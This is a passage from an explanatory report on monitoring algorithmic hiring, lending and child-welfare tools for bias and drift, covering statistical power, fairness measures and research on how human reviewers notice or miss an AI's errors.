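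Each split of the data leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes gaps harder to detect. The next table shows the smallest gap that a significance test would detect 80% of the time if the comparison group has 800 applicants a month and a selection rate of 30%. Each figure is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80% of the time), except the one for ten applicants in one month. That sample is too small for this approximation, so its figure comes from the exact probabilities.

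| Applicants from the smaller group each month | One month's data | Three months' data | A year's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| 40 | 21 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 29 points | 24 points | 12 points |

The 40 applicants might be women over 50 in group B. Bias can affect this subgroup without affecting women, older people or group B as a whole, so researchers urge monitors to check intersections of protected groups. But a monitor would need a year of data to detect a six-point gap in such a small group. With ten applicants in a month, the gap is not significant if the tool selects even one of them, so the test reliably detects only a selection rate close to zero. With eight applicants, the test would usually miss even a rate of zero.

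Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call group sizes this small the "no-power" zone. They calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before a test can show that it is at a disadvantage. They also compared their tests with the common rule of flagging any gap above ten percentage points. They trained models on records of US criminal defendants and on US census data, randomly dividing each dataset 20 times. For one small intersectional group of defendants, the ten-point rule flagged unfairness in about half of the divisions, so the result depended on how the data happened to be divided. In a large group in the census data, the rule missed a smaller but statistically significant gap.

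Their method uses the ordinary test when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. If any of these counts is lower, it switches to a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible gaps however few people there are. A very wide range means that the data are inconclusive, which the monitor couldn't learn from "no significant difference" alone. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect was 33 points, so the result was not evidence that the model treated age groups alike.

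As a workable compromise, the employer can chart the largest groups and busiest jobs every month and test smaller ones once a year on pooled data, printing the smallest detectable gap next to each result. The employer should decide in advance which comparisons to make. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors who can choose among many measures may report only the flattering ones, and auditors who can choose among groups face the same temptation.

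### Which measure to watch

Selection rates are the easiest figures to chart, but they may not capture the harm that matters most. Roy and colleagues suggest choosing the measure by asking what each type of error does to people. If a sepsis alarm misses a patient, treatment comes late, so the most important comparison is the share of sepsis cases missed in each group. Intensive care doctors use the predicted probability of death itself when they talk to families, so calibration matters most there.

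An employer that uses a system to screen out applicants should watch the equal-opportunity gap most closely, which is the difference between groups in how often qualified applicants are rejected. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities should also watch calibration within groups. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that a check based only on who falls above or below a cutoff can miss how inaccurate the probabilities are and whether the worst errors fall on one group.

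Explanations of individual decisions are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Many systems can list how much each input raised or lowered a person's score, and an overseer might assume that a tool is still sound if these explanations haven't changed. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested that assumption on 7,214 records of US defendants. They trained a model to predict who would reoffend, then added random noise to the inputs of the test cases without changing the model. A false positive is a person whom the model wrongly labels as likely to reoffend.

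| | Before the noise | After the noise |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, protected group | 37.8% | 70.4% |
| False-positive rate, other group | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy, protected group | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy, other group | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, while false positives rose by 33 points in the protected group and by 26 in the other. Yet the ten most influential inputs, averaged over all the explanations, were the same as before. Their order changed under one type of noise but not under a milder type. Age, one of the inputs the researchers had disturbed, was not among the top five before or after.

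The explanations accurately described how the model used its inputs. The model hadn't changed, but the people it was assessing had. The same is true of any fixed model whose applicants change, so reading a sensible explanation on every file doesn't protect a hiring manager against this problem. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the noise was artificial and strong. The gap was also 28 points wide before the researchers intervened, so the bias was present from the start and then grew.

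Whether the gap grew depends on how it is measured. The difference between the two false-positive rates rose from 28 to 34 points after the noise, but the ratio of the protected group's rate to the other group's fell from 3.7 to 1.9. A monitor who charted the ratio would therefore have reported an improvement. The baseline record should say whether the organisation will measure a gap as a difference or as a ratio.

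Zafar and colleagues propose combining several warning signs that people can measure without knowing anyone's true outcome, such as changes in the inputs. The combined system raised an alert in every test, but they didn't run it on data where nothing had changed, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### While the outcomes are still unknown

A monitor could not have charted those false-positive rates as they rose, because it takes years to learn who reoffends. Employers and lenders also have to wait for data on job performance and repayment. If a recruit's first appraisal comes after 12 months and a chart of the results needs another four months to reach its alarm limit, the alarm comes 16 months after the tool changed, whereas a chart of selection rates would have raised it after four months.

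The monitor can shorten the wait with earlier signs, such as a missed first payment or the end of a probation period. These are only useful if they predict the later outcome equally well in both groups, which the organisation can check on older cases. The organisation also has to compare people at the same stage. Suppose 2% of borrowers in both groups default within six months and 8% within two years. If most of group B's loans are six months old and most of group A's are two years old, group B's overall default rate will look much lower. Comparing every loan at six months shows the same 2% rate in both groups.

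A lender can also estimate performance from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each of 100 approved borrowers an 80% chance of repaying, the lender can expect about 80 to repay. Zafar and colleagues include an estimate of this kind among their warning signs. The estimate works only while the model is well calibrated, so it fails when a monitor most needs it, after repayment rates have changed but the model's probabilities have not. In the earlier example, the repayment rate among group B's approved borrowers fell to 68%, but the estimate would still have been 80%.

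Once the loans have ended, that lender can tell the two explanations apart by the share of approved borrowers who repaid. The share will be 68% if group B's applicants have become less likely to repay, and 76% if the model has started to reject more of the applicants who would repay. With 410 approved borrowers, the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish 68% from 76%.

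The employer in the running example can't count on this. Of the 48 people selected, 40 turn out to be good at the job whether group B still has 100 qualified applicants or only 80, so a year of appraisals would look the same in either case. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes, in discussing lending, that the textbook version of the equal-opportunity gap assumes everyone's outcome becomes known, whatever the decision was.

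The two cases differ in the rejected applications. Of the 152 people from group B whom the tool turns away each month, 60 are qualified in the first case and 40 in the second. Someone would have to read those files to tell which case it is, and one reviewer's sample of 20 is too small to distinguish them reliably, since it would contain about eight qualified people on average in the first case and five in the second.

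## What reviewers of single cases notice and miss

Each of the employer's ten reviewers sees 20 applicants from group B a month. When the tool's selection rate for the group falls from 30% at launch to 24%, the average number recommended to each reviewer falls from 6 to 4.8 a month. Few reviewers would notice, because chance alone typically moves the monthly count up or down by about two. A reviewer sees four or fewer recommendations in about 24% of months at launch and in 46% of months after the fall. In a third of the later months, the reviewer still sees at least six.

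A reviewer who kept a written tally could eventually detect the change. Suppose the reviewer knows the launch rate, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 24%. Then:

applicants needed = ((1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.842 × √(0.24 × 0.76)) ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 344

At 20 applicants a month, that takes about 17 months. If all ten reviewers pooled their tallies, it would take less than two.

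A reviewer who reads the files carefully may still not notice the change. If group B still has 100 qualified applicants a month, each reviewer's monthly share of the tool's rejections now includes about six qualified people from that group, up from about five at launch. Even a reviewer who recognised all six as qualified would see only one more mistake a month, of a kind the tool has always made. Each reviewer also sees the tool reject about 20 qualified people from group A every month, so rejecting one from group B doesn't stand out.

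Learning the outcome of each case may not help much either. The health-technology site DHInsights reports on two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond well to a treatment and those who wouldn't. Physicians treated the patients one at a time and didn't notice that the AI's labels failed to predict recovery, even though they saw whether each patient recovered. In the second experiment, they also didn't notice that the treatment had no effect on anyone. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study.

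### Noticing an error and being ready to object

A reviewer who never objects to the tool may be unable to see its mistakes, or may see them and not report them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports a problem, given the evidence they see.

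Both can be calculated from two shares. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong rejections that the reviewer objects to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct rejections that the reviewer objects to anyway. Z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(16%) is about −1. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

evidence threshold: c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting. The table applies this to the 152 people from group B whom the tool now rejects each month, of whom 60 are qualified and 92 are not.

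| | Reluctant reviewer | Readier reviewer | More sensitive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects when the applicant is qualified | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Objects when the applicant is not qualified | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Correct objections, out of 60 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Mistaken objections, out of 92 | 9 | 20 | 9 |

The reviewer who overrides more readily catches 12 more mistakes than the reluctant one, but also makes 11 more mistaken objections and is no better at telling the two kinds of applicant apart. An employer that counted only overrides would rank this reviewer first.

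Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard of unfairness. In the table, every rejection of a qualified person counts as something the reviewer should catch. Such a rejection is a mistake but not necessarily unfair, since the tool also rejects half of the qualified people in group A. Equal selection rates and equal opportunity can't be used to judge a single file, because both compare group totals. A case reviewer needs a standard that applies to one applicant, such as whether the tool would have recommended the same person if they had belonged to group A. That is hard to judge from reading the file, but an employer could test it by changing the relevant details and running the tool again.

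An AI's recommendations can also move a person's threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in the UK each work through 20 word puzzles, ten as practice with feedback and ten as a test without it. For each puzzle, participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone. Three groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these got only the recommendations, one also got explanations, and one also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendations.

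Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone if they got only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower if they also got an explanation. For comparison, the reluctant and readier reviewers in the table differ by 0.51. In both groups that got recommendations, the threshold also fell between practice and test. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. Knowing more about the subject made people more sensitive but had no effect on the threshold.

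The experiment measured how readily people said yes to a theme, not how readily they objected to the AI, so an employer can't use it to predict which way a recruiter's threshold would move. But it shows that the threshold can move while accuracy stays the same, so an employer that checked only its reviewers' accuracy would miss the change.

### Professionals who knew which AI discriminated

Researchers at the European Commission tested what professionals do when they know that an AI discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The researchers measured how applicants would do in a job by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They measured how applicants would treat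 a lender by lending them a small sum, tripling it, and letting them decide how much to send back.

The researchers then trained AIs to predict these results. The fair AIs used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory ones, which the paper calls "generic", also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a discriminatory one. The AI graded each applicant's characteristics and each applicant overall. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

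Participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally, but neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory AI still changed the results. Participants without an AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not shrink. With the discriminatory AI, participants discriminated against both women and Italians.

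A weak influence can have a large effect if it always pushes the same way. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a man and a woman, and participants would normally choose the man half of the time. If the AI prefers the man in every pair and this raises his chance to 55%, participants choose 550 men and 450 women, so women are selected at 0.82 times the rate of men. Most participants would still say, with some justification, that they had made up their own minds.

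Before making any choices, participants had said what kinds of applicants they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. These preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the AI's advice, not automation bias, and that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

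Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following their AI, whichever kind they had, so people with the discriminatory AI had a financial reason not to correct for its bias. Professionals can face a similar pressure at work. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

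The researchers announced the bias at the start, so the study did not test whether people can discover one. Reviewers of a tool that has drifted get no such announcement, so they will probably do no better. Participants could have assumed that the organisers had approved the discriminatory AI, whereas news that a trusted tool has recently become biased might alarm reviewers more, which might help them. How closely people follow a biased AI also varies. Participants in a résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington followed one much more closely than these professionals did.

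### Too much reliance or too little

A tool that has drifted against group B is too harsh on its members and rejects people it should have selected. Experts may correct such mistakes less fully if they believe an AI made them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to re-mark one student exercise each. Each teacher saw a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct, along with a first mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers got work that deserved 8, so the first mark was too harsh, and others got work that deserved 2, so it was too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the first mark.

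| Average distance from the fair mark, in points | "A colleague gave the first mark" | "An AI gave the first mark" |
|---|---|---|
| First mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| First mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In the harsh case, the raw averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimate a statistically significant difference of 0.30 points, or 22%. The difference in the lenient case is not statistically significant, though its margin of error is wide. Although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, even the teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague's harsh mark ended up 1.4 points away from it on average.

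Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is mixed. From their statistical analysis, Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect in the harsh case to teachers thinking the AI more able than a colleague. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both cases. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, which is a reason not to assume that they make the best reviewers. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' margins of error overlap.

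Other experts hardly react to an AI's scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different years of past decisions, and each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw, so some applicants had a better score in their file by luck.

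Which score officers happened to see made little difference. Among applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and bigger disagreements between the models did not have consistently bigger effects. But the confidence interval, from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, doesn't rule out a moderate influence. At the upper end, showing officers the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

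The university had also introduced the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject. Officers who treat a score this way protect applicants from a drifting model even if they never notice the drift. But a good model can't help them much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

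The same person can be prone both to following an AI too much and to following it too little. Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed two experiments in which people gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. In one, non-experts made judgements about art, and in the other, participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgements about skin conditions.

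| | Art (244 people) | Dermatology (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group was better at resisting bad advice, but seldom used good advice to correct its own mistakes. In the art experiment, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation of −0.42). Signal detection theory predicts this pattern if people differ more in how readily they accept advice than in how well they can tell good advice from bad.

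So an employer gains little by appointing reviewers who are simply sceptical. They would override good recommendations along with bad ones, and Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment with professionals suggests that the reviewers' own preferences would influence some of the resulting decisions. An employer needs reviewers who object in the right cases, as some child welfare workers have done. But Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitoring an AI were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

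### How a good start can lower vigilance

Reviewers have little reason to check a tool that has worked well for months. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this problem mathematically. In the model, checking a case takes effort but guarantees the right decision, so a reviewer checks only if the AI's chance of being wrong outweighs the effort of checking.

In a simplified version, suppose the effort of checking a case matters to the reviewer a fifth as much as a right decision. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the reviewer checks every case and gets them all right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and gets 85% right, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. Real checking is imperfect, which makes the effect smaller, but Dell'Acqua argues that the basic trade-off between AI quality and human effort remains.

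Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, and the recruiters had to pick out the applicants whose maths was good enough. They judged four applications alone and eight with an AI's help, and were told each time whether they were right. The main test was the remaining 32, on which they got no feedback. All the recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was.

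| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score that also counts confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weakest AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The weak AI therefore seems to have made people more careful, and there is less sign that the better one made them careless.

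The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The 75% and 85% groups were right about equally often (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage appears only in the score that also counts the recruiters' confidence, where it is borderline (p = 0.06). Over-reliance alone also cannot explain the 85% group's results. If these recruiters had always followed their AI, they would have been right in about 85% of cases instead of 74%.

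Each AI's accuracy stayed constant in this experiment, but the model suggests what could happen if an accurate AI got worse. A reviewer who believes that an AI is right 85% of the time doesn't check its work. If its accuracy falls to 65%, checking becomes worthwhile, but the reviewer still believes the old figure and, without checking, seldom sees evidence against it. A reviewer who had started with an AI that was right 75% of the time would already be checking when the decline began. A successful fairness test at launch could have the same effect as high initial accuracy, by giving reviewers a good reason to stop looking for bias.

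### When the AI changes part-way through

Few experiments seem to involve an AI that gets worse while people are using it, and those few have examined accuracy or trust, not gaps between groups.

The most direct evidence comes from Liu's reanalysis of a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which 100 people worked through 30 problems with an AI's advice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th problem. This group chose a good move about 70% of the time in the ten problems before the change, but only 21% of the time in the five after it, roughly what they would have scored by following the AI blindly. In the last five problems, their score rose to 33%.

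The players had also chosen a move before seeing each piece of advice, and these first choices did not get worse in the same way. They could still play as well as before, but the advice led them to choose worse moves. Liu separately examined 48 players who had done well enough before the change for a meaningful comparison. By the last five problems, only four had returned to at least 90% of their earlier level.

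People can also overreact to an AI's errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right. Partway through, the researchers inserted a few confident but wrong answers. Participants then bet less, and the more of these answers they had seen, the less they bet, up to a point. About 25 answers after the AI returned to normal, they were getting better again at judging when it was right, but they still placed lower bets and so earned less than they could have.

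Sometimes people don't react at all. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for studying trust in AI, reports 25 occasions when the machine's side of the work got worse. In 16 of them, the person's measured trust did not change in the next step, and experts were no quicker to respond than anyone else.

These differences may depend on how obvious the errors were. A bettor who loses money on a confident answer has a strong sign that something is wrong, but a recruiter who reads a plausible rejection has almost none and may never learn that it was a mistake.

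The size and speed of the change probably matter too. In the chess experiment, the quality of the advice dropped by 60 percentage points from one problem to the next. If group B still has 100 qualified applicants a month, the hiring tool's accuracy falls only from 70% to 66% for that group, and from 70% to 69.2% for all 1,000 applicants. Each reviewer sees only a tenth of those applicants.

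## Where human reviewers have reduced bias in practice

Reviewers often fail to notice a tool's bias, yet their final decisions can still be fairer than its recommendations. Researchers have found this at a Danish job portal, an Asian microlender and a child welfare office in Pennsylvania. Spotting bias seems to have played only a small part in making the decisions fairer. In all three cases the bias was there from the start, so the studies don't test whether reviewers would correct bias that developed later.

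### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal. When an employer has a vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 suitable people. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. Recruiters may work through the list before searching, or skip it.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya of Jobindex and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the AI's ranked list of candidates for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. To see what the AI would have done alone, the researchers took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for that job.

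Their measure is conditional demographic parity, which holds when equally qualified women and men have the same chance of selection:

ratio = share of qualified women selected ÷ share of qualified men selected

A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women are under-represented. In the main analysis, however, Kaya and Bogers counted everyone with a CV online that month as qualified, so the measure reverts to an ordinary selection-rate ratio. In a month with many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, the ratio could fall even if recruiters treated male and female electricians alike.

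Across all jobs, the AI alone scored 0.699, recruiters who skipped the list scored 0.813, and recruiters who used it scored 0.854. The table shows the candidates at each stage.

| | List skipped | List used: candidates from the list | List used: candidates from later searches | List used: all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list | – | 0.710 | – | – |
| Viewed by the recruiter | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
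| Clicked for details | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone, but the evidence that the combination is fairer than recruiters alone is weak. Their scores differ by 0.041 (given as 0.063 in the paper's text, which doesn't match its table), and recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, partly by how hard a job looked and which industry it was in. The averages imply that the top of the list scored about 0.71 in jobs where recruiters used it and 0.68 where they skipped it. This difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters did anything, so the choice of jobs could explain most of the apparent benefit.

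The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is stronger because it comes from the same jobs. In jobs where recruiters used the AI's list, the top candidates on the list scored 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from it scored 0.791. The recruiters' own searches raised the final score to 0.854.

The recruiters probably didn't do this by noticing that women were missing, because Jobindex's search results leave out names, photos, birth dates and gender. They might sometimes have guessed gender from other details, though. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a diverse shortlist, perhaps unconsciously. A simpler possibility is that recruiters departed from the AI's ranking for a reason unrelated to gender, such as weighing candidates' experience differently.

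The researchers also think careful attention helps, because the ratio rises from viewing to clicking to contacting. They suspect the ratio varies from month to month because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job when it is busy. They didn't test either idea by comparing recruiters who had more time with those who had less. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness, so replacing some recruiters would probably have changed little.

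The AI had learned from how candidates responded when recruiters contacted them, so its training data covered only people recruiters had already chosen. Until September 2021, the search results had shown recruiters names and photos. Jobindex didn't retrain the model during the study, so nobody knows whether the recruiters' more balanced choices would have made its recommendations fairer.

Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio for contacted candidates rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the AI's own recommendations in those jobs rose too, so the cause is at least as likely to be a change in whose CVs were online.

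The results also varied widely between occupations, which the overall scores don't show. When the researchers compared only people with CVs in the same field, the ratio for contacted candidates was 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. In childcare it was 0.73, although women had 64% of the CVs. Men had the advantage in 85% of the 87 job categories.

### Loan evaluators who could see the model's reasons

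The Jobindex researchers could only observe what recruiters chose to do. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, instead ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information loan evaluators had, whether they worked with an AI, and whether they saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

*Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), an account from Lu's university, describes both files. The smaller one held 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. The larger one added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards and visits to places such as malls and hospitals.

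| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company's usual process, before AI | 12.8% |
| People alone, with the larger file | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the larger file | 5.2% |
| People with the AI, its explanations and the larger file | 3.1% |

Loans approved by people and AI together had 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 than loans approved by the AI alone. People improved on the AI only when they had both the larger file and the explanations. Default rates cover only approved borrowers, so these figures don't show how many creditworthy applicants each process rejected.

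The AI favoured men because it treated online gaming as a strong sign of creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play. Lu and Zhang report that the gender gap shrank when evaluators had both the larger file and the explanations, because the combination made them think again and connect the details the AI relied on with others it had overlooked. For example, an evaluator who learned that a woman's score was low because she bought no gaming cards might look at her shopping and payment records instead.

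The school gives no figure for how much the gap shrank, and it may have shrunk for another reason. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which Lu co-wrote, found that human evaluators on a micro-lending platform favoured women, partly from preference and partly from beliefs about how well women repay. If the evaluators in the experiment had the same leaning, their bias may have partly cancelled the AI's. This would help only while the AI favoured men. If it later began to favour women, the same evaluators would widen the gap.

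*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a related field experiment on when loan evaluators are right to disagree with an algorithm. Evaluators saw either limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the benefit varied between the four conditions.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* says the loan officers were encouraged to question the AI. In the interview that follows, however, Lu says the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. Seeing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

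The most useful cue was a recommendation that seemed to contradict itself. For example, an algorithm might rate an applicant as high risk while listing a steady income and no missed payments among its main reasons. Evaluators who simply judged applicants by a different method disagreed with the algorithm more often, but this didn't improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

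Lu calls the results fairer because fewer good borrowers missed out on loans, but gives no separate figures for men and women or for ethnic groups. If the corrections helped two groups equally, the gap between them would stay the same.

An evaluator can question the weight a tool gives to gaming because that weight looks odd. With drift, the evaluator may see nothing odd, because a tool's explanations can stay the same while its errors grow, as they did in Zafar and colleagues' experiment.

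### Call screeners and a disputed racial gap

The third case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Before running the tool, a caseworker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then reads the report and the score, and makes the final decision.

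Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions up to May 2018 with those the tool would have made alone. They assumed the tool would investigate every child who scored 15 or more. The last two rows of the table are derived from their figures.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
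| The tool alone would have investigated | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool investigated | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Share the workers investigated, if the tool would have | 69% | 65% | 3 points |
| Share the workers investigated, if the tool would not have | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

The workers more than halved the gap, and their decisions were still less unequal than the tool's when the researchers tried other cut-off scores. The last two rows show that, whatever the tool would have recommended, the workers were somewhat more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one, so they did not narrow the gap by being more lenient towards Black children.

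The gap shrank because the workers followed the tool only loosely. They investigated 67% of all the children the tool would have investigated, and 42% of the others. If they had applied those two rates to both races, only a quarter of the tool's gap would have remained:

20 points × (0.67 − 0.42) = 5 points

The actual gap was nine points because of the differences in the last two rows. These differences don't prove that the workers were biased, since Black children may have had higher average scores within each category, or more serious allegations against their families.

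Interviews with 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021 help explain the disagreements. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's history with public services and too little to the current allegation. In one case the researchers watched, a child scored the maximum of 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose. Some workers said they deliberately allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. But most described the smaller gap as an unintended result of looking at each case as a whole, according to a 2022 post by one of the researchers for GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota. The researchers had told the workers about the smaller gap before asking them to explain it.

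The workers' decisions were less accurate by the tool's own standard. They matched later outcomes 46.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the tool alone. The outcomes were new reports about a child and placements in foster care, and many workers thought these were poor measures of whether a child was in danger. Cheng and colleagues also could not know what would have happened if the workers had decided the opposite.

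Researchers have since disagreed about who deserves credit for the smaller gap. The county said the tool had reduced racial disparities, but Stapleton told the Associated Press that the county was "making strong statements that I think are misleading". *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by HRDAG, a US group of human rights statisticians, describes the tool as biased.

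Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) defend the tool in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they found that the racial gap in investigations was 10.9 points before the tool was introduced and shrank by 3.3 points afterwards, or by 6.0 points among the highest-risk reports. They call Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it.

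The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the gap was 11.3 points before workers had the tool, 9 points when they had it, and 20 points for the tool alone.

The main dispute is over the value of discretion. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of the improvement to a rule that limits it. Under this rule, if a child scores above 17, the county investigates unless a supervisor explicitly decides otherwise. In their yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply when the county adopted the tool and then grew again, but the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted. Because the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, other changes at the time could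 have contributed to these results.

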